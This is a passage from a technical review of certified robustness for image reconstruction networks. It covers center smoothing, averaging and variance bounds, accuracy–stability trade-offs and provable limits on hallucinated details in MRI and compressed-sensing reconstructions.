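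The certified budgets ε were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and the ratio of ε to the smoothing noise σ was 2 or 1.5. A ratio of 1 was used only in other experiments. At a ratio of 2, σ grows from 0.1 to 0.5 as the budget grows. Each network was trained with the same noise level used for smoothing, so the certificates for budgets of 0.2 and 1.0 belong to different networks, and a user has to choose the budget before training.

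For every setting, they took fifty random test images and plotted the median certified output radius ε_out and the median smoothing error, which is the distance between the base model's output and the smoothed output. Neither compares the output with the true image. Two datasets, five budgets and two ratios require 1,000 certificates, which take between 17 and 50 hours on one graphics card at one to three minutes each.

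Kumar and Goldstein plot the results without tabulating the values. Both medians rise with the budget, and the smoothing error stays well below the certified radius. A ratio of 2 gives smaller certified radii than a ratio of 1.5, which they attribute to the lower noise. The trends are the same when the output is measured in angular distance instead of TV distance.

Repeating the TV test with networks trained on noiseless measurements worsened both the certified radius and the smoothing error, but the certificates remained nontrivial. This fits the effect of jittering. A network trained without noise passes more of it into the image, so the noisy reconstructions scatter more widely and the ball around them has to be larger.

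### Reading the certified distances

Kumar and Goldstein put their total variation (TV) curves in perspective by giving the maximum distance as 1,458 for MNIST and 5,766 for CIFAR-10. The true maxima are twice as large, but even the correct values would be poor reference points, because a certified distance that is small relative to the maximum could still allow a whole digit to disappear. For example, a white stroke 20 pixels long and 3 pixels wide, roughly a handwritten 1, has a TV of 46, the length of its outline. Erasing it is a change of 46, or about 3% of 1,458.

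TV distance also gives a lot of weight to faint noise. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 per pixel changes it by about 82, nearly twice as much as erasing the 1. A certified distance of 82 might therefore mean either barely visible grain or the loss of everything in the picture.

Angular distance is a little easier to interpret. A distance of 0.1 is an angle of 18 degrees, which for two images of norm 10 means a Euclidean distance of 3.1. A certificate of 0.5 would be trivial for images without negative pixels, because the angle between two such images is never more than 90 degrees.

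In the same paper, Kumar and Goldstein certified a face detector, and this result needs no such conversion because it bounds the overlap between the boxes drawn around a face before and after a perturbation. With ε/σ = 2, the median certificate guaranteed an overlap of at least 80% for every budget up to 0.5. A reconstruction certificate would be more useful if it bounded something comparable, such as the contrast of a lesion, but nobody seems to have tried this with compressed measurements.

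### How large the budgets were

The scaling of the Gaussian matrix, which Kumar and Goldstein do not state, affects the relative size of the smoothing noise as well as that of the budget. For a digit of norm 10, a budget of 1.0 and ε/σ = 2, the two common conventions give:

| | Entries of variance 1/256 | Entries of variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the measurements | 10 | 160 |
| Budget as a share of that norm | 10% | 0.6% |
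| Smoothing noise as a share of that norm | 80% | 5% |
| Largest change in the pseudo-inverse's image | 1.33 | 0.083 |

The smoothing noise has a norm of 8 under both conventions. Under the first, the network's task is hard because the pseudo-inverse produces an image of the digit with norm 5.7 plus noise of norm 5.6, and the network has to return nearly the same digit from most such inputs. Under the second, the noise in the image has a norm of only 0.35, and the certificate covers correspondingly smaller perturbations relative to the measurements. The smallest budget, 0.2, is 2% of the measurement norm under the first convention and about 0.1% under the second.

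Photographs have larger norms. If the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image have a root-mean-square of 0.54, the image's norm is 30, and a budget of 1.0 is 3.3% or 0.2% of the measurement norm.

### Paying for noise in every direction

Without the exact scaling, the certificates can't be compared with a known worst case for the full model. But the pseudo-inverse alone has a known worst case, so it can serve as a test of how tight center smoothing is. Take 256 measurements of 784 pixels, entries of variance 1/256 and ε/σ = 2. The true change is at most 1.33ε. The certificate can be worked out from the singular values:

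1. Each of the 256 measurements receives noise with standard deviation ε/2, so the noise has a norm of about 8ε.
2. The pseudo-inverse multiplies the norm of random noise by about 0.70. A typical noisy image therefore lies 5.6ε from the image without noise.
3. The algorithm has to return one of its 10,000 noisy images. The most central one still lies about 4.5ε from the image without noise.
4. Two independent noise patterns in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular. By Pythagoras, the distance from the output to another noisy image is typically 7.2ε, and 98.5% of the distances are below 7.9ε.
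5. Center smoothing's factor of 3 turns this into a certified output radius of about 24ε.

The certificate is 18 times the true worst case. For a budget of 1.0 it is 24, more than four times the norm of the image. Rescaling A changes both numbers by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 18. For CIFAR-10 photographs, the same calculation gives a certificate of about 10ε, which is 25 times the true change of 0.41ε.

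The third step counts against the method because, in this example, smoothing moves the pseudo-inverse's output by 4.5ε, more than three times the 1.33ε that the worst adversary could have moved it.

With the exact smallest ball, the output would be the image without noise and the factor would fall from 3 to 2, but the certificate would still be too loose, at about 12.5ε. Most of the remaining looseness comes from the noise. The adversary puts the whole budget into one direction, but the noise has to cover all 256 because the adversary might choose any of them, and the distance to the output adds up the noise from every direction.

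So the looseness depends on how many directions the base model responds to. Suppose a linear method has the same gain in some number of perpendicular measurement directions and ignores the rest. With ε/σ = 2, center smoothing then overstates the worst case by these factors:

| Directions with equal gain | Certificate divided by true worst case |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 7.3 |
| 50 | 15 |
| 256 | 34 |

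This supports Kumar and Goldstein's main argument for their method, that it benefits when the outputs vary in only a few ways, however many pixels they have. A network that has learned what digits look like can remove most of the noise and leave only small variations in slant, thickness or position. If those variations have about ten degrees of freedom and a gain near 1, the certificate for a digit is about 7ε under the 1/256 scaling. For a digit of norm 10, this gives a useful limit of 1.5 at a budget of 0.2, but the limit of 7.3 at a budget of 1.0 rules out little. Under the variance-1 scaling, both limits would be sixteen times smaller.

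By comparison, a network with a proven Lipschitz constant of 3 would give a limit of 4ε for the full reconstruction. To match that limit, center smoothing needs a network that shrinks the scatter left by the pseudo-inverse about sixfold. A good denoiser may well do that, whereas it is hard to prove a Lipschitz constant as low as 3 for an accurate network. So smoothing can still be the better choice for a real network, even though it is a bad choice for a matrix.

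The same calculation explains why a higher ratio of budget to noise helped in the experiment. For the pseudo-inverse, the certificate falls from 45ε at a ratio of 1 to 31ε at 1.5 and 24ε at 2. A higher ratio requires a higher quantile, but in high dimensions nearly all the distances are close together, so the higher quantile raises the certificate only slightly, and the lower noise reduces it by more.

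### Averaging the reconstructions

The obvious alternative is to average the noisy reconstructions. Krainovic and colleagues derive smoothing for inverse problems by replacing the 0/1 loss behind a classifier's vote with squared distance, and the mean of the noisy reconstructions is the image with the smallest average squared distance to them. They also stress the difference between smoothing, which builds a new model around a fixed reconstruction method, and jittering, which only changes how the method is trained. Kumar and Goldstein used both smoothing and jittering.

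In 2019 Adva Wolf derived a bound for averaged reconstructions, which Kumar and Goldstein use as their baseline. It follows from how much two noise clouds overlap. At ε = 2σ, the clouds around y and y + e share about 32% of their probability, so only the other 68% can change the average. If all pixels lie between 0 and 1, two images are at most √n apart, and the average moves by at most

0.68√n

This is 19.04 for an MNIST digit and 37.69 for a CIFAR-10 photograph.

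The bound depends only on ε/σ, so it has the same value at a budget of 0.2 as at 1.0. Center smoothing's certificates in Euclidean distance stayed below the bound for all five budgets on both datasets. But a certificate below the bound can still be weak. A certificate of 15 would be below it, yet would guarantee almost nothing about a digit of norm 10, because replacing that digit with a blank image is a change of only 10.

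The guarantees also differ in kind. Wolf's bound covers every method and every measurement vector, and it requires no samples. Kumar and Goldstein give an example that nearly reaches this bound, a method that returns a black image when one measurement is negative and the brightest possible image when it is positive. No better bound can hold for all methods, so improving on it requires information about how a particular method behaves near a given y. Center smoothing gets this information from a million samples.

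Averaging works well on the pseudo-inverse. The noise cancels, so the average is the image reconstructed without noise, and a perturbation moves it by at most 1.33ε. This output is more stable than center smoothing's, but the baseline bound for averaging is much looser than necessary at small budgets because it ignores everything about the method.

Later work on image reconstruction has mostly kept the averaging step. *SMUG* (2023) starts from MoDL, an unrolled network for MRI that becomes unstable under small perturbations, when given twice as many measurements, or when run for 16 rounds instead of the usual 8. SMUG smooths the network inside the unrolled rounds, whereas averaging complete reconstructions treats MoDL as a black box. The longer paper, *Robust MRI Reconstruction by Smoothed Unrolling (SMUG)* (2023), adds a theoretical analysis and reports better robustness than ordinary smoothing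 against worst-case perturbations, random noise and changes in the sampling rate.

These MRI results use Fourier measurements. No certificate published since Kumar and Goldstein's seems to have been tested on Gaussian compressed-sensing measurements, so the only direct evidence is one experiment on small images.

### Certificates for a single number

Most later smoothing certificates for continuous outputs concern a single number, such as an angle or a score, so the outputs are easy to sort. The median smoothing of Chiang and colleagues bounds the number by two percentiles, and a variant called α-smoothing discards the highest and lowest outputs before averaging the rest. Images have no natural order, so both methods have to treat each pixel separately, which reduces accuracy.

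In *FS-IQA*, Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2025) used median smoothing to protect models that score image quality. They run the slow first part of the model once, add noise to the 512 numbers it produces and repeat only the fast final part. This cuts running time relative to earlier methods by 99.5% without certification and by 20.6% with it. They convert the noise into a budget for the original image by dividing the noise's standard deviation by the largest gain of a linear approximation to the first part. Because a real network is not linear, the resulting budget is an unproven estimate.

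For a reconstruction method that begins with the pseudo-inverse, the conversion would be exact, because that step is linear. However, running the pseudo-inverse once instead of a million times would save little computation, because it takes only one matrix multiplication and the network that follows takes much more.

Zhang and Frank offer a more promising route. They certify the average of a single output using its variance C over the noisy copies. A perturbation of norm ε then moves the average by at most

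√(C(e^(ε²/σ²) − 1))

If the norm G of the average's gradient is also known, the bound becomes

√(C − σ²G²) · √(e^(ε²/σ²) − 1 − ε²/σ²) + εG

For a linear function, the variance is σ²G², so the first term vanishes and the bound equals the true worst case, εG. In the two-pixel example with a budget of 0.5 and σ = 0.25, using the variance alone gives a bound of 0.37, about the same as center smoothing's 0.36. Adding the gradient lowers the bound to the true worst case of 0.1.

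Zhang and Frank point out a flaw in two earlier methods, RS-Reg and α-smoothing. Those certificates bound the distance between the smoothed model's output on the perturbed input and the base model's output on the unperturbed input, although the user receives the smoothed output in both cases. Center smoothing avoids this problem because it compares two smoothed images.

Zhang and Frank's bounds are for single numbers, but the variance formula extends to whole images. When the average image changes, the component of the image along the direction of change is a single number, so the formula applies to it. The average image therefore moves by at most the bound for the direction with the largest variance.

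Applied to the pseudo-inverse with 256 measurements of 784 pixels, where the true limit is 1.33ε, this gives:

| ε/σ | Center smoothing | Variance bound on the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45ε | 1.7ε |
| 1.5 | 31ε | 2.6ε |
| 2 | 24ε | 4.9ε |

The variance bound is so much smaller because it depends only on the worst direction, not on the sum over all 256. It also works better with more noise, whereas center smoothing works better with less.

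The table assumes that the variances are known exactly. For a neural network they must be estimated, and a certificate requires a proven upper limit on the variance in every direction of a 784-dimensional space, where the covariance matrix has 307,720 distinct entries. Because pixels are bounded, a million samples might be enough for images of this size, but the gap will widen for larger ones. Using the gradient is harder still. Zhang and Frank, who need only its norm, note that estimating a full gradient takes too many samples. An image has a gradient for every pixel, which makes 200,704 numbers for 256 measurements.

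Averaging also blurs the reconstruction when the noisy copies lead to several different plausible images, and no bound on the average prevents this. Center smoothing always returns an image that the base model produced. The difference hardly matters for a network that returns nearly the same image every time.

### Running time

Smoothing is slow both at computing a reconstruction and at certifying one. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls this the method's main weakness and describes a three-way trade-off between the number of samples, the risk of falsely claiming robustness, and the risk of missing real robustness. In center smoothing, using too few samples usually leads to a larger certified radius.

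Kumar and Goldstein's networks were small enough to run about 6,000 to 17,000 times a second. An MRI network that needs a tenth of a second per image would take 33 minutes for a smoothed reconstruction and more than 28 hours for its certificate. The runs are independent, so a hundred graphics cards could finish the certificate in about 17 minutes. That might be acceptable for testing a new reconstruction method on a few hundred scans, but it seems impractical for every patient.

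Larger images also make the statistics harder, because they require more measurements and smoothing must add noise in more directions. Unless the network removes nearly all of that noise, the certified radius grows relative to the true worst case.

### Whether a certificate provides security

In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that certificates for classifiers "may provide more security theater than actual security" when users misunderstand them. They accept the mathematics but object that an attacked input can receive a certificate just as a clean one can. If the attack has already caused a wrong answer, the certificate guarantees that small further changes will not alter it.

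The same happens in reconstruction. Suppose a hospital certifies against perturbations of norm up to 0.5 and an adversary adds one of norm 5. The software still computes a certified radius for the perturbed measurements. This radius limits how far the image could differ for any measurement vector within 0.5 of the received one. The clean vector is 5 away, so the limit does not cover it, and the hospital cannot tell this from the output.

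Cullen and colleagues conclude that a classifier's certificate is a reliable signal only when it is absent. Center smoothing rarely abstains, so it offers less of a signal. An unusually large radius might be a sign that the reconstruction of a scan is uncertain, but this would be a rule of thumb, because no theorem establishes that attacked measurements get larger radii than clean ones.

They also warn that attackers can use certificates to learn where no attack can succeed and search elsewhere, and they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This risk seems smaller for reconstruction. A classifier's certificate gives a region around the input where the label cannot change, whereas ε_out is a single distance in image space and does not indicate which perturbation to try.

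The critique matters less when the concern is a faulty machine rather than an adversary, because an engineer can often measure how large a fault gets. If the matrix entries have variance 1/256 and the digit image has norm 10, a 1% matrix error changes the measurements by about 0.1, which is within the smallest budget that Kumar and Goldstein certified. Two dead channels out of 256 typically add an error of 0.88, which is within the largest budget, but a third would raise the error to 1.08, and the certificate would no longer apply.

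## Why a stable reconstruction can still be wrong

A reconstruction method that always returns the same image of a 7, regardless of the measurements, is perfectly stable but wrong for nearly every scan. No perturbation changes its output, so its gain is zero, and center smoothing would give it a certified output radius of zero.

### From output change to true error

The clean error is the error the method makes on unperturbed measurements. By the triangle inequality, the worst-case error is at most the clean error plus the certified output radius ε_out. It is at least the clean error, because the adversary may choose e = 0. For example, if the clean error is 5 and the certified radius is 0.1, the worst-case error lies between 5 and 5.1. The clean error and the radius must use the same distance, so a certificate in TV distance must be combined with a clean error in TV distance.

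A hospital scanning a new patient cannot compute the clean error, because that requires the true image. The average error on test images is a reasonable estimate for a typical scan, but it can be far off for a patient with a rare abnormality that no test image contains.

The hospital can run a partial check by multiplying the reconstruction by A and comparing the result with y. In the two-pixel example, where A = [3 4] and y = 10, the reconstruction (1, 1) gives 7. Dividing the mismatch of 3 by the singular value 5 shows that the error is at least 0.6. But the reconstruction (−2, 4) gives 10 and passes the check, although it is 5 away from the true image (2, 1).

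No reconstruction method can avoid this problem using the same data. The images (2, 1) and (−2, 4) produce the same measurement, so any method returns the same output for both. The images are 5 apart, so the two errors add up to at least 5, and at least one of them is 2.5 or more.

### How accuracy forces a high gain

Two images with slightly different measurements can in principle be told apart, but only by a sensitive method. Suppose a method f recovers x and x' from clean measurements, each with an error of at most η. The two outputs are then at least ‖x − x'‖ − 2η apart, while the inputs are only ‖A(x − x')‖ apart. The Lipschitz constant L of the method is therefore at least

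(‖x − x'‖ − 2η) / ‖A(x − x')‖

For example, suppose a device records one number for each pair of neighboring pixels, the first pixel plus 0.98 times the second. One image has a flat gray area where another has a fine line that brightens eight pixels by 0.5 and darkens their partners by 0.5. The images are 2 apart, but each of the eight affected measurements changes by only 0.5 − 0.49 = 0.01, so the measurement vectors are 0.028 apart. A method that recovers both images to within 0.1 needs a gain of at least 1.8/0.028, or about 64. A perturbation of norm 0.028 can make the line appear or disappear in that method's reconstruction.

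All the singular values of this matrix are 1.4, so ill-conditioning is not the cause. The pseudo-inverse has a gain of 0.71 in every direction. It is stable because it leaves the line out, and its outputs for the two images differ by only 0.02.

The inequality also works in the other direction. If a method has a Lipschitz constant of L, its error on at least one of the two images is at least

(‖x − x'‖ − L‖A(x − x')‖) / 2

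With L = 3, this is 0.96, almost half the norm of the line. If a method has a certificate instead of a known Lipschitz constant, ε_out replaces L‖A(x − x')‖, provided that the distance between the two measurement vectors is within the budget. A very small certified radius can thus prove that a method gets some images wrong.

*The Troublesome Kernel* proves a slightly different version of the first inequality, in which a single number η bounds both the errors and the distance between the measurements. It also shows that the high gain extends to a small ball of measurement vectors around Ax. The same conclusion holds if the method recovers x well but a nearby image badly.

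### Kernel awareness

The first version of *The Troublesome Kernel* attributes instability to a lack of kernel awareness, meaning that the method tries to distinguish images whose difference lies in or near the null space (also called the kernel). Sparse recovery avoids this when the restricted isometry property holds, because the difference between two distinct sparse images is then never in or near the null space.

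Ordinary training doesn't teach a network where the null space is. If two training images have nearly equal measurements, reducing the training error on both raises the network's gain. The later version of *The Troublesome Kernel* shows the resulting trade-off between accuracy and stability with three copies of the unrolled network ItNet, trained to reconstruct images from about 17% of their Fourier coefficients. The copy trained without noise was the most accurate and the least stable, while the copy trained with a lot of noise was the least accurate and the most stable. Adding noise during training trades accuracy for stability, but the right amount is hard to determine.

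Two other common remedies do not address the cause. One is to require the reconstruction to reproduce the measurements, which both images in the line example very nearly do. The other is to train on several sampling patterns. The trade-off also occurs in imaging problems that are not underdetermined, where ill-conditioning amplifies the noise. *To Be or Not to Be Stable, That Is the Question*, by Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues, analyzes this case.

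Genzel and colleagues replied to the first version that the networks they had tested could be kernel aware. They point to an experiment with the original fastMRI sampling masks, which keep whole vertical lines of frequencies. Under attack, both TV minimization and a Tiramisu network produced line-shaped artefacts that had not appeared with radial masks, even though the vertical masks kept more frequencies (23% instead of 17%). They attribute the artefacts to vertical image features lying closer to the null space of the vertical masks. If so, the weakness came from the measurement matrix and affected the network no more than it affected TV minimization. But the two experiments also used differently prepared images, so the masks may not account for the whole difference.

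Their Gaussian results fit the same view. A network that separated nearly indistinguishable images would have a gain far above the 1.06 that their attack found for the Tiramisu on digits. This is evidence of kernel awareness but not proof, because 1.06 is only a lower bound on the gain.

A kernel-aware method leaves out the faint detail even when it is real. Genzel and colleagues mention that even the winning networks of the fastMRI challenge missed some tiny, rare pathologies, but leave open whether the undersampling had removed those details or the networks were unstable.

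### Stable hallucinations

A hallucination is a realistic-looking detail in the reconstruction that is absent from the true image. A small perturbation can cause an unstable network to produce one, but *The Troublesome Kernel* proves that even a stable network can do so without any perturbation.

Let d be a detail with ‖Ad‖ ≤ δ, and suppose that a method with Lipschitz constant L recovers the image x + d to within δ. Suppose the method is then given the measurements of x, which lacks the detail, with a perturbation of norm at most δ. These measurements are at most 2δ from those of x + d, so the output moves by at most 2Lδ. The reconstruction is therefore within (1 + 2L)δ of x + d, the wrong image. For the fine line, with δ = 0.03 and L = 3, this distance is at most 0.21, so the reconstruction contains a close copy of a line of norm 2 that is absent from x. Reducing L tightens the bound, which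 guarantees an even closer match to the wrong image.

One experiment demonstrated this effect using a brain image with two added details: a Mickey Mouse figure that lay in the null space of the Fourier sampling, and a thumb that clearly affected the measurements. A network trained to recover this image was then used to reconstruct the same brain image without either detail, and it added the Mickey Mouse but not the thumb. Because the network was deliberately trained on the hidden detail, the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but does not measure how often it occurs in practice.

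Another theorem shows that for every method that is accurate on a finite training set, there are larger classes of images, containing that set, on which the method hallucinates with high probability. The proof constructs such a class by adding to a training image a detail that barely changes the measurements. Whether real brain scans form such a class is an empirical question. The theorem also shows that an algorithm designed for a known class can avoid these hallucinations, although the one in the proof just identifies which image in the class produced the measurements.

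### Limits that depend only on the measurements

In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) ask how large such errors have to be for a given measurement vector. They assume that the measurement error has norm below ε and that the true image belongs to a bounded set of realistic images. The measurement process may be nonlinear.

For a measurement vector y, the feasible set contains every realistic image that could have produced y with an allowed error. Its diameter D is the largest distance between any two of these images. Any reconstruction method has an error of at least D/2 on at least one image in the set. In the two-pixel example, if (2, 1) and (−2, 4) are the only realistic images, D is 5 and the best possible answer is the midpoint (0, 2.5). A network trained only on (2, 1) would have no training error but an error of 5 on the other image.

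An upper bound on the error requires two more assumptions, that the method returns only realistic images and that it is consistent, meaning the measurements of its output are within ε of y. The output and the true image then both belong to the feasible set, so the error is at most D. The largest D over all measurement vectors, called the worst-case kernel size, bounds the error for every scan. Unlike a certificate on output change alone, these bounds limit the true error, but they need a reliable description of which images are realistic. Consistency also means that the method can hallucinate a detail d only if ‖Ad‖ is at most 2ε.

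Iagaru and colleagues also prove that some hallucinations are inevitable. Suppose a method always returns a single realistic image, and D is greater than zero. If the method is consistent, or if no allowed measurement error moves its output by as much as D/2, then it hallucinates on at least one image in the feasible set. They conclude that jittering does not protect against hallucinations. A method with a good smoothing certificate can also meet the stability condition, and it then produces a false detail for at least one of the images the certificate is meant to cover.

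This result follows largely from the requirement that every output look realistic. The midpoint of two sharp images is usually a blur, which has a large error but does not count as a hallucination. The theorem does not apply to a method that may return a blur or report that it cannot decide. In practice, users must choose between an output that looks uncertain and one that may be wrong without any visible sign of error.

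### Checking a reconstruction without the true image

The same paper proposes two tests for a new scan. The first searches a collection of images for those whose measurements are within ε of y and reports the two furthest apart. The distance between them estimates D from below and approaches it as the collection grows, provided the samples can come from every part of the realistic set. If the two images differ in something important, the measurements are not enough to determine which is right.

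In the second test, which works only for linear measurements, a user takes a detail such as a cyst, removes the part that the measurements would register, and adds the rest to the reconstruction. If the result still looks realistic, the measurements cannot rule the cyst out. If removing that part ruins the detail, a method consistent with the measurements could not have missed it.

Iagaru and colleagues first tried the theory on MNIST digits reduced to 12 by 12 pixels. They trained three copies of a network to restore the full size, with noise of norm 0, 0.3 or 0.6 in the small images. The closest pairs of small images were only 0.2 to 0.4 apart, so one digit could be mistaken for another even at the lower noise level. In a visual check of 100 test digits, the copy trained without noise produced no hallucinations, and the copy trained with the most noise produced the most. The digits 1, 3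 and 4 were missing from the training data, but the copy trained without noise restored them correctly, so the omission alone does not explain the errors.

That copy may still be unsafe even though it doesn't hallucinate at zero noise. If two digits are 5 apart and their small versions are 0.2 apart, recovering both exactly requires a gain of at least 25.

The automatic search failed on MRI because, among more than 16,500 brain slices at eightfold acceleration, no two had measurements close enough for the difference to pass as noise. In the pasting test, the researchers added or removed blood vessels and inserted a cyst, and a U-Net's reconstructions showed none of these changes. A larger mass lost much of its appearance when they removed its measurable part, so a consistent method could not have falsely added that mass in its original form. These images show that the measurements cannot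 rule out certain details, but they do not show that details of exactly this shape occur in patients.

They also swapped the central ventricle, a fluid-filled cavity, between scans to make 2,000 pairs of images with similar measurements, and kept 1,686 pairs after filtering. The U-Net's larger error on each pair was usually well above the unavoidable error of D/2, but of the same order of magnitude. It sometimes exceeded the estimated D, because that estimate used only two images rather than the whole feasible set.

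On satellite images, a diffusion model (a network that generates images by gradually removing noise) came close to the D/2 limit. This suggests that its reconstructions were near the middle of the feasible set and somewhat less sharp, as a cautious method's should be.

### Gaussian matrices

Neither *The Troublesome Kernel* nor the paper by Iagaru and colleagues tests Gaussian matrices, but their bounds are easy to compute for them. A Gaussian matrix with entries of variance 1/m roughly preserves distances. With m = 256 measurements, the typical deviation is about 4% for a detail chosen before the matrix is drawn. The fine line of norm 2 would therefore change the measurements by about 2 instead of 0.028, and telling the two images apart would take a gain of about 1 instead of 64 or more.

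The same holds for whole datasets. The 70,000 MNIST digits form about 2.4 billion pairs. A standard bound on sums of squared Gaussian numbers shows that, with probability above 99%, 256 measurements preserve at least 0.69 of the distance between every pair of images. No pair therefore forces a gain above 1.45. If these digits were the only realistic images, the worst-case kernel size would be at most 2ε/0.69, or 2.9ε. A consistent method that always returned one of them would have a true error of at most 0.58 at a budget of 0.2. New handwriting never exactly matches a digit in the dataset, so these bounds are only a benchmark and don't guarantee accuracy in real use.

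A high gain in a network for Gaussian measurements of digits is therefore mostly avoidable, unlike in the line example, where accuracy requires it.

The null space of the Gaussian matrix is still large, however, and it contains changes that look much like real details. Subtracting from the fine line the part that the pseudo-inverse can recover leaves one such change. It consists of a copy of the line, at 1 − m/n of its original strength on average, plus a random-looking pattern over the whole image. The measurements of this pattern exactly cancel those of the fainter copy.

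With 256 measurements, the result depends on the image size:

| Image | Strength of the line | Typical size of the pattern per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit (784 numbers) | 67% | 0.034 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph (3,072 numbers) | 92% | 0.010 |

Pixel values here run from 0 to 1. A digit has a clean black background, so a method that uses this fact can reject the pattern, and the line with it. Photographs often contain grain of this size, so adding the line and its pattern would give a second plausible photograph about 1.9 away from the first, and any method would have an error of at least about 0.96 on one of them. The random null space protects simple images well, but offers much less protection for photographs measured at 8% of their size. In Kumar and Goldstein's CIFAR-10 experiment, two such photographs would have the same measurement vector, so they would receive the same reconstruction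 and certificate.
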